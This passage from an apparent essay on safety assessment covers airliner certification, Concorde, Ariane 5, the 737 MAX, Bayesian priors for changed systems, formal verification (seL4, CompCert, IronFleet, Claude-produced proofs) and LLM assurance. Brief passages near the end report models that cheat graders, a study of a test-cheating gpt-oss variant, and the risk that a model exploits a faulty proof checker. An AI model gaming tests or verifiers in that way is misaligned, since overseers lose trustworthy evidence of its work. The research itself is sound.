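A monitor protects only against dangers that its designers thought of, and engineers discover many of the others through failures in service. A new system that closely resembles an old one can benefit from those discoveries. Assessors can also use the old system's record to estimate how often the new one will fail. Both benefits depend on the resemblance, and a small change can remove them.

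### How regulators predict an airliner's safety

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, approves each new airliner design before it carries passengers. The case for approval includes calculations that each critical system will fail less than once in a billion hours. Neither tests nor redundancy calculations can establish this rate. Yet once thousands of aircraft of one type have flown for years, their accident records have usually agreed with the predictions. Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, tries to explain this agreement.

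He starts with the differences between tests and real flight. To test whether an engine can survive bird strikes, engineers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Engineers still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. These doubts hardly matter for a modest claim about reliability, but even a slight mismatch between the test and real flight can make a claim of one failure in a billion hours wrong.

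Downer argues that regulators in practice rely on the service history of earlier aircraft. They look at how often the older systems failed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new systems will be about as reliable. This works because manufacturers change airliners very slowly, a practice he calls design stability. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were both expected to save a lot of weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades.

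The industry also learns from its accidents. After two de Havilland Comets were lost in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the corners of the rectangular windows caused stress fractures, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners now have oval windows. Many such lessons are about very specific details, so they are useful only while designs stay similar. These lessons make aircraft safer, but a regulator does not need them to predict the safety of a new design that is similar to an old one with a good record.

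Service history can show that an aircraft is as safe as the regulator predicted, while leaving the prediction for any one system uncertain. If each of an aircraft's 100 dangerous conditions is allowed to occur once in a billion hours, the total is one catastrophe in 10 million hours. By the 3/p rule, 30 million hours without a catastrophe would support that figure with 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly that many hours in ten years. The same fleet would need 1,000 years to confirm the billion-hour figure for a single condition.

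Downer's account also risks circular reasoning. He does not consider composites a radical innovation, but acknowledges that many aviation engineers do. Unless someone defines a small change beforehand, it is easy to call a design incremental if it proves safe and radical if it crashes.

### Why reactors have less to draw on

About 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011, before the Fukushima accident. If each had run for 60 years without a meltdown, the total of 24,000 reactor-years would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no more than one meltdown in 8,000 reactor-years. Downer says that even a perfect record since the start of the nuclear age would fall short of what the American regulator requires by a factor of about ten. The actual record is worse, with estimates of about one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years.

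Reactors also differ from one another far more than airliners do. Some use pressurised water, others boiling water or gas, and each type has gone through several generations. Builders also adapt each plant to local conditions such as earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that those designs were little evidence of how safe other plants were. Downer points out that if an accident at one kind of reactor is irrelevant to another, so are the first kind's years of safe operation.

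He concludes that nuclear regulators have to rely on the tests and models that aviation regulators only appear to rely on. This is convincing for the chance of a meltdown at a whole plant, but less so for individual parts with modest reliability targets. In a few weeks, for example, engineers could test Sizewell B's main shutdown system against its target of one failure in 1,000 demands, regardless of other reactors' records.

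### How much one Concorde crash can show

Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner without close predecessors. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as today's airliners, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, and one crashed on take-off from Paris in July 2000.

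Concorde had never crashed before its crash in July 2000, but that record was very weak evidence of its safety. Even 50,000 flights without a crash would have supported only the claim that it crashed no more than once in about 17,000 flights.

After the Concorde crash, the best single estimate of its crash rate was one in 50,000 flights. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, but with only one crash the 95% confidence interval is wide, from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million.

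Whether this shows that Concorde was more dangerous depends on which aircraft it is compared with. Downer cites an estimate that someone taking a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash, which implies roughly one fatal flight in 10 million. At that rate, 50,000 flights would have had a 0.5% chance of including a crash. But Concorde was designed in the 1960s, so it may be fairer to compare it with other aircraft of its age. If those crashed once in a million flights, the chance would be about 5%.

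Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that Concorde matched this rate of one in a million or was ten times worse. One crash in 50,000 flights is 6.4 times as likely at the worse rate, so the assessor's confidence in that rate rises from 50% to 86%. The crash is therefore substantial evidence that Concorde was worse, but far from conclusive.

Downer also says that regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety. If its flights lasted four hours each, the fleet flew 200,000 hours. An aircraft that just met the limit of one catastrophe in 10 million hours would have had a 2% chance of having one in that time. So the regulators were probably wrong, although Concorde may have been unlucky.

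The details of the accident give some support to Downer's view that novelty was to blame. Concorde housed several engines together, which the rules forbid on other airliners, and this contributed to the crash. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, made only 55 passenger flights and crashed twice in its lifetime. Two types of aircraft are still a small sample, but Downer's main point is that nobody could have known beforehand that Concorde was safe, even if it was, because it made so few flights and there were no similar aircraft to learn from.

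### Ariane 5: a limit that the old rocket never reached

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains why the software failed on the new rocket.

Two identical units measured the rocket's position and movement. Before launch, part of their software worked out which way the units were facing. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last few seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it anyway, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

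The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds to exceed this limit, but Ariane 5 gained it five times as fast. The number became too large, and the backup unit shut down. The main unit did the same a fraction of a second later, then sent diagnostic data that the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

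The changed assumption was that horizontal speed would stay low while this part of the software was running. The engineers had found seven variables at risk of becoming too large and protected four, leaving three unprotected to limit the computer's workload. They believed that these three either could not physically become too large or had a wide safety margin. This was true of horizontal speed only on Ariane 4.

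No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have shown whether the software could cope with a faster trajectory, because a clean record was equally likely either way. The likelihood ratio was therefore exactly 1, and the record should not have changed anyone's confidence on that question.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test feeding the unit simulated signals for the new trajectory would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran one, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The old record therefore gave false confidence and was also a reason for omitting the test that would have corrected it.

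The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers list every assumption in the software about the values it receives, and state each device's limits of use. Such a list would have let them check the speed limit against the new trajectory. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency accepted all the recommendations and promised to test the units' electronics with real trajectories.

### The 737 MAX: an old sensor with a new job

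The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as the latest version of an aircraft that airlines had flown since the 1960s. According to the University of Michigan's *Boeing 737 Max*, the FAA reviewed existing technology less strictly and assumed that new 737s were largely the same as approved ones.

One difference was a control function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS used readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift.

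A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The two crashes killed 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected that a faulty sensor had wrongly indicated a stall, which made MCAS push the nose down. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's ability to reset itself and repeat its commands as the second.

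Earlier 737s did not have MCAS, which could push the MAX's nose down in response to a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor. The assumption that such a reading could not make the aircraft dive therefore no longer held, and any false readings that earlier 737s had survived were no evidence about what the same reading would do on a MAX.

Suppose, for illustration, that MCAS relies on one sensor, which gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 hours. To keep catastrophes to no more than one per billion hours, pilots would have to recover from all but one in 10,000 of the resulting dives. An assessor would need very good evidence about how pilots respond to a failure that most of them have never experienced. If MCAS needed two sensors to agree, safety would depend much less on the pilots, provided that the sensors did not fail for the same reason.

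The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, examined the approval process in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete function during certification, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*, and Boeing changed the design of MCAS during that process. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* reports that Boeing's description of MCAS lacked full details of when it activated and how far it could push the nose down. The panel also found that the process for approving modified aircraft did not adequately address the combined effect of several changes or how pilots would cope.

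An assessor with a full description of the aircraft could have found the problem before the first flight by asking what input each new function takes from the older parts, and what would happen if that input were wrong. Measuring how much had changed would not have helped, because most of the aircraft was familiar.

The MAX therefore shows a limit to the confidence that design stability can justify. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. He also says regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification", so safety depended on the judgement of people at companies like Boeing. If he is right, similarity to earlier aircraft justifies less confidence when that judgement gets worse, even if the designs change as little as before.

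### When the new system is certainly no worse

Suppose an assessor has checked every change and is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. The assessor could then use the probability distribution for the old system's reliability as the prior for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this gives results that are too optimistic once testing begins, even though it looks cautious.

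Suppose, for example, that the old system is equally likely to be good, failing on one demand in 10,000, or bad, failing on one in 100. The assessor uses the same two possibilities for the new system, which then passes 1,000 tests. A bad system would almost never pass them all, so the assessor is now nearly certain that the new system is good, and its expected probability of failure per demand is about one in 10,000.

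But the new system might be only a partial improvement, failing on one demand in 1,000 if the old one was bad. A system that fails this often has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the clean result no longer rules out the worse possibility. After the tests, there is still a 29% chance that the new system is of this kind, and the expected probability of failure across both possibilities is about one in 2,800. This is 3.6 times the figure from the shortcut, even though the new system is, in every case, at least as good as the assessor assumed.

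The partial improvement makes the system safer but the remaining faults harder to find by testing. This can happen even if we are certain that the new system is "no worse" than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues therefore use a least favourable prior in which the new system is exactly as good as the old one if the old one was very reliable. If the old one was less reliable than a threshold, the new one improves only to that threshold. After n clean tests, the threshold is roughly 1/n plus the expected probability of failure. A system at the threshold fails often enough to matter but still has a reasonable chance of passing every test.

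In one example, a smooth curve describes the old system's reliability, with an average of one failure in 1,000 demands. The table compares the conservative results with those from using that curve directly as the prior.

| Clean tests of the new system | Expected probability of failure, old curve as prior | Expected probability of failure, least favourable prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
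| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The shortcut causes little error after 1,000 tests, but after 100,000 it makes the new system look about three times as reliable as the assessor can justify, so the error is largest for the strictest claims.

### When there is some doubt

Assessors are rarely certain that a new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect of some doubt, using the earlier example of the self-driving car that needed 69 million miles without a death. The assessor is again 90% confident that this car, now the old version, meets the hundredfold goal, and wants 95% confidence that a new version is at least as safe as human drivers.

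Let θ be the confidence that the old version meets the goal, and φ the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. The least favourable prior then has three possibilities:

- Both versions only just meet the goal. This has probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both versions are slightly worse than human drivers. This has probability 1 − θ.
- The old version is almost perfect, but the new one is slightly worse than human drivers. This has probability 1 − φ.

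If the old version has driven a miles and the new one b miles, all without a death, the odds that the new version is safe enough are approximately

(θ + φ − 1) × e^(−ε(a + b)) ÷ [(1 − θ) × e^(−p(a + b)) + (1 − φ) × e^(−pb)],

where ε is the death rate at the goal and p is the human rate. The old version's miles are evidence against the second possibility. They are no evidence against the third, because an almost perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway. Only the new version's own miles can reduce that doubt.

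If φ is 99%, the three possibilities start at 89%, 10% and 1%. After 69 million clean miles by the old version, the odds that the new one is safe enough are about 15 to 1. The assessor needs 19 to 1, so the new version must drive another 19 million miles. If φ is 80%, the odds are less than 3 to 1, and the new version must drive about 177 million more miles by the formula, or around 170 million according to Zhao and colleagues. If φ were 100%, the old version's miles would count in full and the new version would not need to drive any.

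| Clean miles by the old version | New miles needed, φ = 99% | New miles needed, φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 500 million | none | 162 million |
| 10 billion | none | 258 million |
| 20 billion | 59 million | 359 million |
| 30 billion | 160 million | 460 million |

As the old version drives more miles without a death, the number of miles the new version has to drive first falls, then rises. An old version that only just met its goal would be expected to have about three deaths in 30 billion miles, and would have only a 4% chance of none. A record of no deaths over that distance therefore suggests that the old version was much better than its goal. In the least favourable prior, the old version is that good only in the third possibility, where the new version is worse than human drivers, so further success by the old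 version makes that possibility more likely.

This result depends on the assessor having stated only an overall chance that the new version is no worse than the old one. Most people would also expect the successor to an almost perfect car to be very good. An assessor who can justify this as a separate belief should add it, and the requirement may then stop rising. Even when the requirement does rise, 100 extra miles by the old version add only about one mile to it.

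The 80% column matters more in practice. The new version is probably better than the old one, yet it needs far more than 69 million miles because the assessor's doubts add up. A 10% doubt about the old version and a 20% doubt about the comparison leave only 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal. An assessor with direct grounds for 90% confidence in the new version could assess it separately and require 69 million miles, but it would be a mistake to assume that those grounds carry over from the old version.

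### What supports a claim of "no worse"

The value of φ has to come from evidence about the change. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes several kinds of evidence. For example, the developer may have built the new system with better methods or fixed known faults. Better methods sometimes produce a poor system, and fixes sometimes introduce new faults, so the assessor can look at how often similar changes have made systems worse.

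Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor could cautiously set the figure for a bug fix at 50%, because programmers are more likely to improve a program than to harm it. In the car example, 50% is too low to be useful. After the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, the new one would need about 303 million, more than the 275 million the classical rule requires of a car with no history.

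Adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system supports a stronger claim. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new system fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so it cannot be less reliable. The assessor then needs to check that the addition cannot cause failures. MCAS on the 737 MAX would not have passed this check, since it could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

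### What "proven in use" requires

A "proven in use" argument relies on the service record of the system itself or of a very similar one. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such a record only if it comes from an identical system used under identical conditions, according to Salako and colleagues. Good results from a slightly different version, or from slightly different use, do not count.

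Other regulators allow more reliance on earlier designs. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Littlewood and colleagues found that nobody had expressed such claims mathematically or studied what they imply for assessing a new system.

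The strict rule would have excluded the misleading evidence in both accidents described here, because Ariane 5 used nearly the same software under different conditions and the 737 MAX was a different system in much the same conditions. But it would also exclude most of the experience that Downer credits for the safety of airliners, since no new model is identical to the last. Salako and colleagues object that small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically, so a good record with a slightly different system is still relevant evidence.

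The objection is reasonable, but an assessor who wants to use such a record still has to list what has changed, find out which assumptions the old system's success depended on, and justify a value for φ. For a strict target, that value has to be very high.

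## Verified software: what a mathematical proof leaves uncertain

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, usually with software that checks each step of the proof. Such a proof can cover every input the program could receive, whereas a service record is evidence only about the conditions a system has operated under.

A proof about software always depends on assumptions about the parts of the system it doesn't cover. These parts typically include the processor, the surrounding software, and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

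### What the seL4 proof covers

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires.

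The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The first is an abstract specification that defines the effect of every request a program can make. The second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code that runs. Klein and colleagues proved that each later version behaves only in ways the previous one allows. About 80% of the properties they proved concern invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One example is that every link in a list of tasks points to the right task.

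Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for every line of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proof rules out crashes and many common programming errors if its assumptions hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, and the table gives the main ones.

| Assumption | What could defeat it |
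|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | A programming mistake in those lines |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | A mistake there, before the proof begins to apply |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A faulty chip, or a cosmic ray that changes the memory |
| No other device overwrites the kernel's memory | An unverified driver for a device that can write to memory directly |
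| Secrets can leak only through channels in the model | An attacker who learns a secret by timing the kernel |

The project's developers know that the last assumption is false. Their proof of confidentiality therefore covers leaks through the kernel's storage, but not through timing. The other proofs don't need this assumption.

In 2009, the proof also depended on the compiler being correct. The project has since removed that assumption on some processors by verifying the compiler's output with automatic tools. The proof still depends on some assumptions about the proof checker and logic itself, but the project considers these much less likely to cause problems than the ones in the table.

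A list like this is useful even though any item on it could fail, because an assessor can examine a few specific claims before the system runs instead of reading thousands of lines of code. The list depends on the configuration, since seL4 does not have every proof for every processor.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

Ordinary compilers contain many bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

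In three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced a wrong program.

Comparing compilers' outputs would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that separately written programs often failed together, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest that most compiler bugs are in parts that different teams design very differently.

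One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found 11 bugs in it, according to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). Six were in the front end, which processes the source code before the verified part takes over, and caused CompCert to produce wrong programs. One of these bugs made a program evaluate −1 as greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. A later tool in the chain caught the resulting errors. The remaining three bugs made the compiler crash.

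Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end, which optimises the program, although they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could not make CompCert's development version compile a program incorrectly. By then, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

Regehr, who took part in the study, later ran a million random programs through one new version of CompCert and another million through the next, and found no errors in either. By the 3/p rule, each result supports 95% confidence that the version mistranslates no more than about three such programs in a million.

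With their optimisers turned off, GCC made only one mistake in the same two million programs, and a third compiler, Clang, made none. So these tests can't show that CompCert is more reliable than a simple non-optimising compiler. Regehr's argument for CompCert is that it produces better code than GCC and Clang do without optimisation, and that those two would mistranslate a few of the programs with optimisation on.

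### Sixteen faults in verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages go missing or machines crash. These protocols are hard to implement. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, tested the systems and found 16 bugs.

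| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before safely writing the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed the same request to take effect twice |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Eight months of searching found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, whereas users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing these totals directly, because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. The search is still good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered. IronFleet, the system with the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting code.

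Some faults came from properties that the proof did not cover. In one system, a server could crash if another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function responsible came from verified code and returned the right answers, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

The most worrying bug was in IronFleet's build tool, which ran the prover and read its output. If the prover crashed, the tool missed the error message and accepted the program, even if the program contained a plainly false statement. The distributed version of IronFleet also included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash, so a user could see any program pass without being proved.

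The 16 bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts met. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for this code that detect 13 of the bugs. An assessor can run such tests before a system enters service, and they take far less work than testing the whole system.

### From a proof to a probability

A proof does not come with a probability that the software is free of critical faults, so an assessor has to work one out. Littlewood and Rushby would look for high confidence that the specification captures the critical properties, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. If the specification is right, the assumptions hold and the proof is valid, there can be no critical fault. So

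P(critical fault) ≤ P(specification wrong) + P(an assumption false) + P(proof invalid).

Suppose an assessor puts these at 3%, 1% and 0.01%. The chance of a critical fault is then at most their sum, 4.01%. A perfect proof checker would reduce this only to 4%, but halving the doubt about the specification would reduce it to about 2.5%. An assessor of a backup system like the one at Sizewell B could use the total as the probability of imperfection.

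This bound is cautious, because a gap in the specification does harm only if the code also contains a mistake that the gap lets through. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once, but the code ensured this anyway. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable that protection, the program still passed verification. However, an assessor should not assume that the gap and the coding mistake are independent, since one misunderstanding can cause both.

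Most critical software has no complete proof and relies on a strict development standard. DO-178C, the current guidelines for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical level, 69 for the next, then 62 and 26. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose that the extra work makes an assessor more confident that the software has no serious faults. If p is that confidence and q is the chance that faulty software fails on a given flight, the chance of n flights without a failure is

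p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n.

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If p is 99%, there is at least a 99% chance that the software never causes a serious failure, however long the fleet flies. A low failure rate gives much less protection over many flights. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights when the paper appeared, and software that failed once in a million flights would almost certainly have failed many times over that period.

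Regulators also want some protection in case the software has a fault. Flight tests provide a little, and the first months of service provide more. If p, the probability that the software has no faults, is 99%, and q, the probability that faulty software fails on a given flight, has its least favourable value, then 1,000 flights without a failure give at least a 99.7% chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures, but only about 99.3% for the next 10,000. Rushby and colleagues suggest that a regulator can approve a small fleet for six months, then use its record to justify a larger fleet for the next six. They believe this explains how certification already works in commercial aviation. Early passengers therefore take part in the test, and nearly all of their protection has to come from p.

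Rushby and colleagues propose two ways to find realistic values of p. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives might ever fail because of a particular kind of fault. The other is to count how many such systems have been in use without ever failing that way. They acknowledge that both have weaknesses. Certifiers can give only opinions. The service record is better because it could at least show that an assessor was too optimistic, but supporting 99% would take hundreds of comparable systems, as with Sizewell B's backup.

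### When proofs become cheap

A proof for a small kernel took 20 person-years, which few developers could spare. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of seL4's original proof.

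The project started from fuzz tests, which run part of a library on large numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Claude turned these tests into proofs about every input smaller than 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs concern whether each compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

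No person could review 180 million lines of proof, but Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that nobody needs to, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof. A language model that makes a mistake only has to try again. This is a strong reason to trust the proofs, but the checker does not establish whether the proved properties are the right ones. The software around the checker also needs testing, as IronFleet's build tool showed. Fonseca and colleagues note that correct tools matter even more if the programmer is an adversary. A language model rewarded for passing verification could create a similar problem, because it might learn to exploit a faulty tool.

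The proofs assume a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. They do not cover programs that run several threads at once, libraries loaded while a program is running, or hardware faults. Because the proofs are about the compiled program, they do cover the compiler's mistakes. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a program compiled for x86, a much more widely used type of processor.

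Claude could work on so many libraries partly because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them, so nobody had to specify what each library was for. But a library can pass while giving wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which break a program's implicit rules, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

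Two earlier accidents show that a proof can expose one design fault and miss another. An attempt to prove that Ariane 5's guidance software could not crash at any horizontal speed would have failed, exposing the fault that destroyed the rocket. The same kind of proof could have succeeded for the Airbus A340's warning computer, which ignored the low-fuel signal as its designers had intended. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many things by "formally verified", so an assessor has to ask which property the proof covers.

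Claude also proved some stronger properties: that a compression program in the Linux kernel follows its published standard, and that an interpreter it had written for part of the Python language matches a formal description of that language. According to OpenNET, the interpreter matched the standard version of Python on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases. The comparison was a sensible precaution because the proof could not have revealed a mistake in the formal description.

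Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the faults in CompCert and IronFleet support their claim. Shaw (2026) explains in *Correctness, confidence, and context* why easier proofs don't solve this problem. A specification has to reflect a written requirement, which has to reflect what people need. People leave out much of what they expect because it never occurs to them to mention it.

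Shaw also warns against looking only at code. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its latest code release in February, and the July file contained data rather than code. A proof about the code would have helped only if it covered every file the program might receive.

Proofs that take little work to produce can, however, help to find mistakes in specifications. One method is to break the code deliberately and check that verification fails. An assessor could have found the gap in IronFleet's specification this way. Another is to prove what a specification allows and ask whether anyone would want it. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could move the counter to any value. Both methods can require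 many proof attempts, which used to be a lot of work. But someone who understands the system's purpose still has to recognise that the result is wrong.

### How far proof reaches trained networks

The best-known proofs about trained models concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers replaced a very large table of manoeuvres with 45 small neural networks. Each takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn.

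In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of these networks with a tool called Reluplex. Each network has 300 units that either pass on a number or output zero, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible patterns of units outputting zero. Reluplex could rule out many patterns at once instead of checking each one. It proved that most of the networks would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input for which one network broke a different rule.

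Verification tools can now handle larger networks. The 2025 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, still included ACAS Xu, alongside image classifiers with a few million parameters. By comparison, the largest openly available language models have about a trillion parameters.

Size is one difficulty, and specifying correct behavior is another. ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write down when a turn is necessary, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a cyclist. The usual proof about an image classifier therefore shows only that its answer for one particular picture stays the same if the pixels change slightly. If the classifier mistakes a cyclist for a road sign, the proof can show that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the picture. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI, which would require a proof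 that a system meets a safety specification, have to deal with both difficulties.

Proof is more practical for the ordinary software around a trained model than for the model itself. A verified kernel such as seL4 could restrict an AI agent to the files and connections it has permission to use, and the proof would not depend on how the model works. The assessor would still have to judge whether the permissions are safe, since an agent allowed to send email could send a harmful message.

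## Large language models: what their design and training reveal in advance

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave safely, so an assessor who wants confidence before testing has to look at how its developers designed and trained it. The assessor can learn very little from the design, because the model's behaviour depends on numbers that are set during training. A language model takes in text as a series of short pieces, called tokens, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Its architecture specifies how many layers of arithmetic it uses for each prediction and how the layers connect. The arithmetic uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random, so an untrained model produces gibberish until training changes them.

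Training usually has three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. All three stages can leave the architecture unchanged, so two models with the same architecture can behave very differently.

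In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. They changed what each model believed about its grader's preferences and measured how much its behaviour shifted to match. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version.

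The architecture rules out a few things. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and unless someone connects it to other software, it can only produce text. But the architecture doesn't determine what that text will be. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) points out that trained models lack the separate modules of ordinary programs, so an assessor cannot check them one part at a time.

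### The case for guarding a model instead of trusting it

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should trust trained models as little as possible. They note that because testing cannot confirm very low failure rates, engineers of conventional systems also rely on understanding how the system works, how it could fail, and why it has the properties that safety requires. They estimate that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, then after n hours of testing without a failure they can expect about 10n more failure-free hours.

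Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of understanding infeasible for trained models, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its internal workings are opaque. They would therefore treat the model as an untrusted component and surround it with simpler guards that check what it does. Some guards may need AI themselves, for example to recognise other vehicles. Still simpler guards would check those, and the last layer would be conventional software that engineers fully understand.

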